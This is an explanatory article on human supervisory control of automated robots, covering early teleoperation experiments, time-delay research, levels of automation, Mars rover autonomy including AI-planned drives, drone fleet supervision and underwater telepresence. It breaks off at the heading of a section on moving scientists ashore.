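# Human involvement and supervisory control in highly automated robotic systems

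## What supervisory control is and where the idea came from

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine and a computer controls it from moment to moment to reach them. The person gives instructions in batches, reads the machine's reports, and takes the controls when something goes wrong. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms too far away to steer comfortably by hand. Airliners, planetary rovers and underwater vehicles now use versions of it.

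In 1966 a lost hydrogen bomb lay on a steep slope at the edge of a seabed canyon off Palomares, Spain, with its parachute still attached and moving in the current. Alvin, a small crewed submarine, fixed a marker to the bomb, got caught in the parachute and eventually got free. After that its crew kept their distance, and CURV I, an uncrewed vehicle, made the attachments and raised the bomb. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) begins with this recovery because it showed that a machine could do delicate work on the seabed while its operators stayed on the surface. Thurston Brooks was then a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Thomas Sheridan, an engineering professor, supervised his thesis.

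### The basic terms

A person steering a remote arm watches a television picture, judges how far the claw is from the object it should grip, moves a joystick to reduce the gap, and looks again. This cycle of sensing, comparing and acting is a control loop. In manual control, also called direct control, the person does all of it, with signals going directly from the operator's hands to the arm and sensor readings coming directly back.

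Teleoperation is a broader term than telerobotics. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* defines it as the "extension of a person's sensing and manipulating capability" to a distant place, whether a person or a machine closes the control loop there. A telerobot is a remote machine that carries out parts of a task using its own sensors while a person supervises. In Sheridan's definition, the supervisor sends a computer goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and receives reports on progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. Sheridan treats "supervisory control" as mostly a synonym for telerobotics, except that the subordinate machine may be in the same room as the supervisor. The name comes from an analogy with a boss who directs and checks the work of a human subordinate.

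Supervisory control usually involves two computers. One, near the supervisor, turns commands into messages and makes the machine's reports readable. The other, at the machine, runs its sensors and motors. Control counts as supervisory when a computer closes a control loop on the task itself. If the computer only passes along the movements of a joystick, the person is still in manual control, however much electronics lies in between. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) puts direct and supervisory control at opposite ends of a spectrum.

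### Five functions and one nut

Brooks and Sheridan describe a supervisor of people as someone who plans work, teaches it, monitors it, corrects it, and trusts subordinates to do as directed. The list that later became standard is planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening (the new name for correcting), and learning from experience. Brooks built a system called SUPERMAN, short for supervisory manipulation, that is simple enough to illustrate all five functions. It had an arm with six degrees of freedom (six independent ways of moving), a computer, and a console of special-purpose buttons. One of its tasks was to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box.

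Planning starts with the question of what the computer can know beforehand. The box is fixed to the vehicle, so the arm can reach it with the same joint angles every time. The nut could be anywhere, at any angle. The sensible plan is therefore for the person to find the nut and for the computer to do the rest. (Brooks and Sheridan thought machine vision too unreliable and expensive to find the nut, and expected it to stay that way for many years. That was a limit of 1979 and is no part of the definition.)

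The operator teaches by moving the arm and pressing buttons. The operator puts the hand on the nut and records the position, sets a gripping force, then turns the hand half a turn and records the new position. The operator then adds a short pull away from the bolt and a test of the force it meets. If the force is above 100 on the system's own scale, the nut is still on its thread, so the hand moves back, lets go, returns to the start and turns again. If the force is lower, the nut is free. The operator saves these steps as NUT-OFF, teaches a second program called NUT-IN-BOX, and joins the two under a single button. When the operator presses that button, the computer recalculates the NUT-OFF positions relative to where the hand is at that moment, so the same program works on a nut at any angle. It runs the NUT-IN-BOX positions as recorded, since the box has not moved.

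The supervisor monitors the program while it runs. The screen shows the list of commands, and the computer checks the force on each joint. If the arm hits something, the computer backs it away, sounds a string of beeps and stops until the supervisor responds. The supervisor can intervene by pulling on the manual control, pressing a stop button, or hitting a red panic button that cuts the power.

The last step in the cycle is learning. After a run, the supervisor may have learned that the grip was too weak or the force threshold too high, and can edit the commands and step through them again. Brooks's program for fastening a bolt records this kind of knowledge. It distinguishes a crossed thread, a thread that never engaged, and a finished job, and someone had to know about the two failures before writing tests for them.

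### Delay, and the habit of moving and waiting

With a good robot arm, a clear picture and a cable, a person can remove the nut by controlling the arm directly. This becomes difficult when signals take time to arrive, and supervisory control then becomes worth the trouble.

A signal takes five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back by way of a relay satellite, according to Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*. Under water, delay becomes a problem when the vehicle has no cable. A cable's weight and drag hamper a vehicle at great depth, but without one the signal has to travel as sound. Brooks and Sheridan put the speed of sound in water at about 1,600 metres per second, so each 1,600 metres of depth adds a second in each direction. The sound link also carries only perhaps 30,000 bits per second, against three million for optical fibre.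 They estimated that one coarse picture of 128 by 128 points would take two more seconds to assemble. (Their figures actually give about one second for the four shades of grey they mention; two seconds would be enough for sixteen.) At a depth of 1,600 metres, an operator who moves the stick therefore sees the result three or four seconds later.

By then, the picture shows an earlier position of the claw. An operator who keeps pushing until the claw appears to arrive will overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. Feeling the forces does not help. Sheridan notes that delayed, continuous force feedback to the operator's hand makes the whole control loop unstable.

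Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple task with and without delay. They reported that, under certain circumstances, they could predict how long the task would take with delay from measurements that did not depend on delay. William Ferrell, Sheridan's doctoral student, continued this work in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965). He inserted a delay between the operator's control and the remote hand, and gave people both simple and complex tasks. According to Black, the hand could only move in two directions and grip.

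Most of Ferrell's operators hit on the same strategy without instruction. They made a move, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again. Ferrell called it "move-and-wait". Each move is open loop, which means that the operator makes it without seeing its effect, and the loop closes only during the pause. People did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a job would take under delay. Black gives the ingredients of the prediction in words: the length of the delay, the time the task takes without it, and the number of open-loop moves. In symbols this comes to roughly

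T = T₀ + N × d

where T is the completion time with delay, T₀ the time without it, N the number of moves that end in a wait, and d the delay. Suppose that fitting a peg into a hole takes 6 seconds with no delay and needs 12 such moves. With a delay of 3.5 seconds the job takes 6 + 12 × 3.5 = 48 seconds. The answer is a little low, since Black found that each wait cost slightly more than the delay itself.

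Ferrell had also found that N, the number of waits, increased linearly with the task's index of difficulty, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be moved to the error permitted at the end.

For a master's thesis at MIT, Black tested whether any of this held for a realistic arm. The arm was an Argonne E-2, a master-slave manipulator in which the operator moves one arm, the master, and a second arm copies it in six degrees of freedom. Black switched off the force feedback and used videotape to delay the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds. One recorder wrote the picture onto the tape, and a second read it 26.25 inches further along, with the tape moving at 7.5 inches per second. Three students with no experience of such arms practised for four and a half hours each, then stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over an upright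 peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version, and there were 360 trials in all.

Every subject adopted move-and-wait, again without anyone suggesting it. Average completion time rose linearly with the average number of waits, as it had on Ferrell's simpler device. Jobs took about ten times as long as they did without delay, though Black points out that this factor depends on the 3.5-second delay used.

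The delay hurt precision most. Black timed three parts of each job separately (getting the object, transporting it and positioning it), and positioning took a larger share of the total under delay. Narrowing the hole in the plate from 1 inch to five-eighths made little measurable difference to positioning time when the picture was live, but a clear difference under delay. The formula leaves out the difficulty of holding the master arm still. Operators had to do this for three and a half seconds while they waited, and breathing alone was enough to make the arm drift, so Black recommended a brake.

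Black tested only three subjects, all students, on short tasks chosen to avoid tiring them. But the main finding is a pattern that appeared in every subject and on two quite different machines, and a careful person seems to have no other way to work with a picture that is 3.5 seconds old.

### Closing the loop at the far end

Nobody can shorten the delay to the Moon by much, but N in the formula can be reduced. If one instruction covered six moves, the peg task in the example would need two waits instead of twelve and take 13 seconds instead of 48.

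Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in IEEE Spectrum (1967). Brooks and Sheridan summarise the scheme as a hierarchy of person and computer, modelled on a supervisor and subordinate and meant to handle communication delays in deep space. A computer at the remote site runs the fast control loop, reading the sensors and correcting the arm. The person runs a slower loop around it, sending an instruction and later reading a report.

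In NUT-OFF, the pull, the force reading and the choice between another half turn and letting go all happen beside the bolt. An operator doing the same job by hand over a 3.5-second link would have to stop after every pull to see whether the nut had come away. Over eight half turns, that would add 28 seconds of waiting for the pulls alone. The supervisor waits only for the report at the end, so the delay falls in a loop that runs slowly anyway.

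The scheme is also useful when the link has no delay. Sheridan mentions cases where an arm can avoid a collision or keep hold of an object only by reacting faster than a distant person can. Brooks and Sheridan add that an underwater vehicle that loses its signal should be able to carry on, stop or surface by itself.

Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* describes an alternative to supervisory control, in which the person stays in manual control and sees a prediction drawn over the slow video or sonar image. In simulation, this gave good control in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. A predictor display lets the operator act sooner on a guess about the present, so it needs a good model of the vehicle, whereas supervisory control needs a program that fits the task.

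### What SUPERMAN measured

Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In two, the operator set the speed of the hand with switches or a joystick. The other two used a master-slave arm, with and without force feedback. The six tasks were fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, sorting thirteen blocks into buckets, working a valve, and digging. Operators watched through one or two cameras. The subjects were Brooks, with more than 200 hours of practice; four people with about 20 hours each; and two with three hours.

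Brooks and Sheridan reported in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that supervisory control improved on every kind of manual control except the master-slave arm with force feedback, which was slightly faster than the computer but more prone to error. The gains were largest for fetching and returning the tool, where the operator only had to press a button, and novices gained more than trained operators. Supervisory control also introduced a new kind of error, in which people sorting blocks sometimes pressed the wrong button and sent a block to the wrong bucket.

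Contrary to the overall result, the master-slave arm outperformed the computer in sorting and digging, even without force feedback. Those tasks need little sense of touch, and a person moving an arm naturally does them quickly. Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason for the computer to do worse, since in theory it could copy the best human movement. In practice, it spent time calculating and followed rigid paths, while people adapted as they went.

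Some of the supervisory times are also sums rather than direct measurements. For the nut and the valve, Brooks timed how long people took to reach the part by hand and added the computer's fixed running time. The comparison also leaves out programming time, because the programs were written before timing began. This omission matters because Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, conjectured that programming plus running would become quicker than manual work once a task was complex enough. The SUPERMAN data neither confirmed nor refuted that conjecture.

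The largest gap is that SUPERMAN was never tested with a delay, because the equipment for it was not ready in time. Brooks and Sheridan argued that this made it a hard test for supervisory control, since a delay could only hurt the manual operator. The argument is reasonable, and some direct evidence supports it. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a similar system with three increasingly automatic levels of control and found an advantage for supervisory control both without a delay and with a three-second delay.

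Brooks and Sheridan also noticed afterwards that subjects had complained of boredom and fatigue during the manual runs and needed rests, but had done the supervisory runs back to back without complaint. Nobody had planned to measure this, and the runs were short.

### Ten levels and four stages

Supervisory control leaves open how much the computer does and how much it refers back to the person. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles included a scale of ten levels for describing this. The version most people now quote is a later restatement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase it runs:

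| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
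| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer determines that it should |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, without regard to the person |

The scale is mostly about decisions, so Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension, four stages of a task that a designer can automate separately. Information acquisition is sensing and recording, such as reading the force on the hand as it pulls at the nut. Information analysis is working out what the readings mean, such as that a force above 100 means the nut is still on its thread. Decision selection is choosing what to do next, in this case whether to give the nut another half turn or let go. Action implementation is carrying out that choice. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system may gather almost all its information automatically and leave nearly every decision to a person. Critics have since questioned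 whether autonomy comes in levels at all.

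## Supervision: directing Mars rovers and fleets of drones

Radio delay makes steering a robot by hand slow on the Moon and rules it out on Mars. Mars is 225 million kilometres away on average, so a signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way. In December 2025, when the planets were 362 million kilometres apart, it took twenty minutes. At that distance, an operator using move-and-wait on the twelve-move peg task would spend eight hours waiting. Mars rover operators therefore send one to three days of work at a time and find out afterwards how it went.

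NASA's Perseverance is a car-sized rover with six wheels and a drill on a two-metre arm. It landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates it, and JPL's engineers have published unusually frank accounts of how they divide the work with the rover.

### One planning cycle

A cycle starts when the rover's latest data reach Earth. Engineers called downlink analysts check what the wheels and arm did and whether anything stopped early. Scientists look at the new pictures, choose what they want next, and then negotiate over what the rover will do.

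*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a Mars rover team accepted a risk to meet a scientific goal. In March 2025 the scientists badly wanted the rover to grind a clean patch on a rock named Great Mountain. The drill's operators noted that the surface was rougher than their guidelines allowed, but the team went ahead. The feet that brace the drill slipped, and the rover failed to grind the patch. In July the scientists chose a rock so small that it would probably turn under the drill. The engineers discussed whether this could damage the rover and accepted the risk after deciding that it could only interrupt the work. The rock did creep across the ground until the rover stopped, but by then the drill had cut deep enough for the instruments to use the patch.

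Once the team has a goal, engineers called rover planners write the commands. For a long drive, they study images taken from orbit and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. They also draw zones that the rover must stay inside or avoid. NASA describes planners wearing 3D glasses to study the route, and scientists on these missions often speak of feeling as if they were on Mars. The team tests the commands in simulation and sends them through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas.

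Nobody can intervene while the rover carries out the plan. The supervisor of Brooks's SUPERMAN arm had a panic button, but a Mars rover has to carry its own safeguards on board. During a drive, for instance, the software compares the rover's tilt with a fixed limit eight times a second. When the next data arrive, the analysts review the faults, which include any interruption of a command. Many are harmless. A rover told to drive as far as it can before a set time will normally end the day with a fault, because the time limit interrupts the drive command.

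Each cycle is one wait in the move-and-wait formula, so a team can get more done if each task takes fewer cycles. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rover team removed one cycle from the process of grinding and examining a patch of rock. This used to take three cycles: one to photograph and assess possible targets, one to grind, and one to place the instruments. To assess a target, operators had to check that the arm, the drill and several tools could reach it without hitting anything. This took hours, and if any check failed, they had to start again with another target. A program called Target Wizard now does most of these checks in seconds, which allowed the team to drop the first cycle.

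Without that cycle, the team had no close-up photographs and knew less exactly where the drill would land. It therefore accepted 87% confidence in the drill's position, instead of 99.7%, for checks where a mistake would waste time, but kept 99.7% for checks that protect the hardware. The first six patches made this way all succeeded.

The rover still stops between grinding a rock and placing its instruments so that people can inspect the result. Two of the instruments must sit about 2.5 and 5 centimetres from the surface, and grinding can heap up debris or crack the rock in ways that nobody can predict that precisely.

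### How AutoNav finds a path

Between waypoints, a program called AutoNav steers the rover. The rover's cameras take stereo photographs as it drives, and AutoNav turns each pair into a three-dimensional map of the terrain up to 15 metres ahead, according to Mars Daily. Each pair covers 600,000 points, compared with the 20 used by Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover.

AutoNav then tests possible paths against the map. For each short stretch, normally about a metre, it draws a box around every place the wheels might end up, given how much the rover is likely to slip on a slope of that angle. It then checks the worst case inside the box: how far a wheel could drop, how close the rover's belly would come to a rock, and how far the body would tilt. More expected slip makes the boxes bigger, which rules out more paths. The rover drives along a path that passes, then looks again. If none passes,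 it stops and reports this.

The rover also has to know where it is for the planners' keep-out zones to work. It measures its movement by comparing successive pictures, and small errors add up. As the uncertainty grows, the software enlarges the forbidden zones and shrinks the permitted ones, until eventually no path is left and the drive ends. Engineers have been working on a remedy in which the rover matches a panorama of its surroundings to a map made from orbit. The rover used this method in operation on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive. The first attempt failed, but the next two gave identical results, and the rover corrected its position estimate without waiting for anyone on Earth.

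Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can work out its next move while driving. Letting the rover steer therefore barely slows it down, and the team often does so. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes the rover crossing a boulder field half a kilometre wide, on a general route that people had chosen, in about a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed.

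On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world. It had driven 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years, passing the 45.16 kilometres that the rover Opportunity covered in almost fifteen. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) gives much of the credit to AutoNav, which it says evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the distance. The figure for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, was about 5%.

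The words "evaluated the terrain" matter here, because the rover does not always act on the evaluation. Verma and colleagues break down the first 30 kilometres, up to September 2024, by driving mode:

| What the rover did | Share of distance |
| --- | --- |
| Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75.0% |
| Mapped the ground and would stop, but not swerve, for a hazard | 0.6% |
| Mapped the ground but followed the path sent from Earth regardless | 15.3% |
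| Followed the path sent from Earth without mapping | 9.1% |

The first three rows add up to the 90%, but in the third row people had picked the path, and the rover would have followed it whatever the map showed. The share in which the rover chose its own way is about three quarters, and Maimone and colleagues give almost the same number for December 2025. That is still a very large share, and it is a better measure than the 90% of how much Perseverance drives itself.

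The share of driving done autonomously also depends on the terrain. On 20 March 2024 the rover entered an area with steeper slopes and more rocks, where AutoNav kept stopping because it couldn't find a path. For two months people planned every drive, going only as far as they could confirm was safe from the latest images. The 35 drives in that period averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav.

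Perseverance could probably have done better, because its software limits were cautious. The software rejected any path that would tilt the rover more than 16 degrees, a limit based on tests of an earlier rover's double in pure sand. Engineers reviewed the settings one by one. They raised the tilt limit to 20 degrees and later to 24, after thousands of simulated drives had shown no loss of safety, and reduced the required clearance under the belly from 25 centimetres to 20. The emergency limit of 25 degrees did not change. Perseverance then climbed the crater rim largely under its own steering, though loose sand stopped it often. Adjusting the rover's safety limits was also a form of supervision, though a slower one than daily planning.

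### How the rover reschedules its day

Until October 2023, the team on Earth set the time of every rover activity in advance. The planners could not know exactly how long a drive would last or how cold a motor would be, so they assumed the worst case and added a margin. When the rover finished early, it sat idle with its computer on, draining its battery.

On 5 October 2023 the mission handed scheduling to the Onboard Planner, software on the rover. People still choose the activities and set constraints, such as which must come first and how late each may start, but the software decides when to do them. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists the events that make the planner reschedule: the start of a plan, the rover waking up, an activity failing, an activity ending earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount, and a timer running out, which happens about once an hour while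 the rover is awake. The planner places activities one at a time and never moves one it has already placed. It can miss a better schedule this way, but the calculation is short enough for a slow computer and certain to finish.

Heating and sleep complicate the planning of a rover's day. Motors and instruments must be warm before they move, and warming them takes longer in the morning cold. Two activities close together can share heating. The rover also uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so it naps during the day, and the planner must schedule these naps around its work.

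The planner's benefit is clearest when something goes wrong. Twice in the first weeks, a fault stopped the rover partway through collecting a sample. Each time, the planner cancelled the heating and waking hours that the rest of the job would have needed, which saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge. In the following weekend's plan, the rover finished the sample on the third attempt and still had enough energy to drive more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that the team would have needed three more planning cycles to reach the same point under the old system. On another occasion, a heater took nearly half an hour longer than any model predicted. The planner waited for the heating to finish, whereas under the old fixed schedule the rover would have tried to move a cold arm and failed.

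Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the overall gain in science productivity at more than 10%. That figure depends on an estimate of how the mission would have gone without the planner, which Verma and colleagues thought nearly impossible to project accurately. Direct counts also show gains. The planner added almost 800 metres of driving in its first year by letting drives start sooner and run a little later. The team can also mark activities as optional, to be done only if there is energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that the rover completed 96% of these optional activities and that they added about 7.7% to its activities.

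The rover's onboard planner saved about a tenth of the generator's output in its first year, but roughly half of that energy was wasted. The wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for all its driving over the same period. This was mostly because the human planners on Earth still relied on pessimistic models of power use, so they asked the rover to do less than it could. Of 45 weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery more than 90% full. Once a rover can make good use of spare time, its supervisors' caution limits how much it does, and it will take them a while to learn how much to ask.

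The rover team had to learn to trust the planner before switching to it. They converted old plans into new ones to see how the software would run them, carried out three short trials on Mars, and trained more than 150 staff. By September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans, and no fault had forced the mission to return to the old method.

### Two drives that an AI model planned

AutoNav and the Onboard Planner both work within a plan that people have made. In December 2025, JPL tried automating part of that planning. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, on 8 and 10 December, for which a generative AI model running on Earth chose the waypoints. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which can interpret images as well as text.

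The model received high-resolution pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to make sure the flight software would accept them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

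Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. JPL's engineers first gave the model data and lessons from years of driving. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The two accounts differ slightly on the human role. JPL says the model planned the route without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data they rely on. Anthropic says the rover's drivers reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images that the model had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Most likely, the model drew the route without human help and people corrected it afterwards. On the ten-level scale, that would be about level 5, where the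 computer proposes one option and a person approves it.

Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve the time it takes to plan a route. That forecast is based on two drives and comes from the company that makes the model. The drives show that a general-purpose model could do a job that only trained specialists had done in 28 years of Mars rovers. They are weaker evidence of how often the model would make a bad mistake, or whether a reviewer with half the time would catch it.

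### The work that people kept

People now do less of the work of steering Mars rovers around rocks, timing the day's activities and checking targets for the drill. Their role in drawing routes may shrink next. They still choose where to go, which rocks matter and which risks are worth taking, and they deal with whatever the designers did not foresee.

An example of the last kind came in early 2024, when the brakes on one of the steering motors closed abruptly for the third time. The design allows for five such events per motor over the mission. The team stopped all driving for two weeks and traced the problem to the wiring. To save on electronics, pairs of brakes shared a circuit, so the brake on a jammed motor could not close until the other motor had stopped moving. The team fixed the problem by changing nine settings. No software on the rover could have connected a few hard stops with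 the wiring and the need to keep driving for another decade.

The team that handles the rover's driving, arm and sampling has had up to 60 engineers, not counting scientists. A new rover planner may need a year of half-time training. Between September 2024 and December 2025 the team lost 25 members to layoffs, budget cuts and other jobs, and the mission replaced only 40% of them. Maimone and colleagues still call the period very productive, but some longer-term engineering slowed down.

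### How many robots can one person supervise?

Dozens of people supervise a single Mars rover. Companies that inspect buildings or deliver parcels by drone need each person to supervise several aircraft, since employing a pilot for every one would eliminate most of the savings.

The standard estimate is a number called fan-out. Suppose that a robot can work unattended for a while, called its neglect time, and then needs a person's attention for a shorter while, called its interaction time. One full cycle is the sum of the two. The operator is busy with this robot only during the interaction time, so the number of robots that fit into the cycle is

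fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can work alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention (its interaction time), one operator can manage five robots. While the first robot works alone, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of the other four, then return to the first just as it needs help.

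Now suppose the operator needs 30 seconds to work out what a robot has been doing before giving it a command. The robot waits during this time and the operator can't do anything else, so the interaction really takes 60 seconds. Fan-out falls from 5 robots to 120 / 60 + 1 = 3. Measurements that start when the operator gives the first command will miss these 30 seconds.

The formula is optimistic in other ways too. At a fan-out of 5, the operator in the example is busy for the whole of every 150-second cycle. This works only if the robots need help one at a time. If all five stop at once, the last one waits two minutes, and a drone waiting in the air drains its battery. The formula also assumes that the robots are independent, though two drones may need help because they are in each other's way, and that the operator's attention never lapses.

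*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six professional drone pilots knew the state of a mission and its safety as the number of drones grew. The researchers built a display for a mixed-reality headset that shows the drones moving through a miniature city on a virtual table. The pilots used it to supervise simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. The drones flew their routes automatically, but the pilot could redraw a route or take over one drone by hand.

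In a simulator study, six pilots could each supervise and control five to ten drones and still keep track of the whole mission. With more drones, they stopped following the mission and only reacted to alerts. A simulator study this small can't establish the exact limit, and a different display or task would surely change it. But the change of strategy is more interesting than the limit, because it would not show up in fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. A pilot who only reacts to alerts may still attend to every drone on time, and so seem to have spare capacity, while no longer knowing what is going on.

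In an early version of Xu and colleagues' design, when a pilot selected a drone, the view automatically centred on it, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots could take control faster, which according to the formula means a shorter interaction time and a higher fan-out. But they complained that they lost their sense of the wider mission, which the formula doesn't account for. Xu and colleagues replaced the automatic view with a gentler zoom. They also limited manual flying to one drone at a time and had the others carry on, resolve conflicts between their routes, return home or hold their position. Much of the pilots' capacity therefore came from what the drones could do unattended.

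Parcel delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline have built aircraft that fly the whole trip automatically, and one pilot can oversee several. If each aircraft needs ten seconds of attention in a ten-minute flight, the neglect time is 590 seconds and fan-out is 590 / 10 + 1 = 60. That might be right in ordinary conditions. But if a thunderstorm reaches all 60 aircraft together, the pilot needs ten minutes to deal with them one by one, which is as long as the flight. A fleet of that size is safe only if the aircraft can turn back or land without being told. The safe number of delivery aircraft per pilot therefore depends on the worst few minutes, and an average over quiet flights is close to useless for estimating it.

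Aviation regulators have started cautiously. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones allowed a remote pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Under the European Union's 2019 drone regulation, an operator whose flights fall outside the low-risk category and the standard scenarios must apply to a national authority with a risk assessment of that operation. In both systems, the applicant has to show that the operation is safe, which for one pilot with many aircraft includes showing what the aircraft will do when several need help at once. Neither system uses a fan-out calculation to set the number of aircraft a pilot may fly.

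## Presence at a distance: working through underwater vehicles

A pilot supervising fifteen drones has little attention to spare for any one of them, whereas in deep-sea research a roomful of people, sometimes with dozens more on shore, look at the seafloor through a single vehicle. Some of them report that after a while they forget the room and feel as if they were on the seafloor. Engineers call this sense of being at a remote site telepresence.

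The futurist Patrick Gunkel came up with the word "telepresence", and Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, introduced it to readers of the magazine Omni in *Telepresence* (Minsky, 1980). Minsky wanted mechanical hands that felt so much like the operator's own that nobody would notice the difference. The essay describes a camera that Steve Moulton, an engineer at Philco, mounted on top of a building in Philadelphia. Moulton wore a helmet with a screen attached, and the camera turned whenever the helmet did. Minsky wrote that leaning over was "kind of creepy", though the wearer was in no danger of falling.

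People have since used "telepresence" in several ways. Oceanographers often use it to refer to equipment, so a "telepresence-enabled" ship is one that can stream its video to shore by satellite. Kip Hodges, a planetary scientist quoted in ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space*, requires the robot to respond within a fraction of a second, which depends on the communications link. Draper, Kaber and Usher, in *Telepresence*, use "experiential telepresence" for the feeling itself, which Sheridan (1996), in *Further Musings on the Psychophysics of Presence*, describes as the experience of "being there". If telepresence is a feeling, researchers can ask what produces it and whether it helps people do the work.

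### Jason and its control van

Jason is a remotely operated vehicle, or ROV, which means it works on the end of a cable. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts built the first version in the 1980s. As WHOI's *Remotely Operated Vehicle Jason* explains, a ten-kilometre fibre-optic cable carries power and commands down and live video up. The cable leads to Medea, a camera sled that absorbs the heaving of the ship and views the scene from above. A tether about 70 metres long connects Medea to Jason. According to the National Deep Submergence Facility's *Capabilities*, the current Jason can work at 6,500 metres, has made more than 1,200 dives, and once stayed down for over nine days.

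David Mindell, now a historian of engineering at MIT, joined the laboratory that developed Jason as a junior engineer in 1988. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015) describes Jason as having almost no automation on board. Even when it held a constant depth, a computer on the ship closed the control loop. Light travels down ten kilometres of glass fibre and back in about a tenth of a millisecond, so it hardly mattered which end the computer was at. The same arrangement would work poorly for a robot on the Moon because signals would take much longer to travel.

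The operators sat in a darkened van on the ship's back deck, under a wall of five or six monitors. The pilot flew Jason. An engineer watched the vehicle's systems and ran the cable winch, and a navigator tracked the ship, sled and vehicle and could move the ship a few metres with one keystroke. A data logger changed the videotapes. The chief scientist usually sat directly behind the pilot and directed the dive, and there was room for ten or twenty other scientists, engineers, students and film crew. The arrangement has changed little, though WHOI's *JASON at-sea personnel requirements* now specifies six people per watch, three from the vehicle team and three from the science party, who generally work four hours on and eight off.

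Mindell writes that the people in the van talked constantly about what the cameras and sensors showed, and that this discussion, together with the pictures, made them feel they were on the seafloor. If someone bumped Mindell's chair, it could seem for a moment that the vehicle, Jason, had hit a rock. Martin Bowen, who piloted Jason, described the same state: "I forget about my body".

The pictures were no better than ordinary colour television, so telepresence does not require a superb image. It also does not require control, because the chief scientist steered only by talking to the pilot, and most of the others in the van did not steer at all.

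Mindell's claim that conversation produced the feeling is harder to assess. It relies on the memories of people who loved the work, and it comes from a book that argues for keeping people closely involved with robots. Mindell gives no comparison with a silent van showing the same pictures. But the claim is plausible, because talking about the seafloor keeps people's attention on it and away from their physical surroundings.

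### What Alvin offers

Alvin, the crewed submarine that took part in the search for the lost bomb off Palomares, still takes people to the seafloor. A pilot and two scientists sit in a titanium sphere about two metres across and look out through small portholes. Since an overhaul completed in 2022, Alvin has been able to dive to 6,500 metres, the same depth as Jason. That puts 99% of the seafloor within reach, according to the National Deep Submergence Facility's *Dive with Alvin*.

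Scientists aboard Alvin see the site directly, and the submarine can move without a cable. Its two robotic arms collect rocks and delicate animals, though Minsky complained in 1980 that nobody could tie a knot with the arm it had then. But a dive lasts up to ten hours, and WHOI estimates that four to six of those are spent on the bottom. At that rate, Jason's longest dive gave about as much seafloor time as forty Alvin dives.

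Physical presence also isolates people. In *The Marvel of Telepresence*, the deep-sea biologist Scott France (2014) compares diving in person with working through remote video, drawing on experience of both. When France first dived in Alvin, as a graduate student, the three people in the sphere had to rely on their own expertise to judge whether an animal deserved a closer look. In 2014 France was a science lead on the Okeanos Explorer, a US government research ship that sends live ROV video to scientists around the country. More than 35 of them joined the chat during one dive. When a fish appeared that nobody on board could name, an expert on shore phoned the control room to identify it.

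A biologist inside Alvin is therefore closer to the animal but may know less about it than a colleague watching a screen. Alvin is most useful when people already know where to look. Sentry, an underwater vehicle that works without a cable, can survey an area first, and scientists can then visit a promising site in Alvin within hours.

### Moving the scientists ashore

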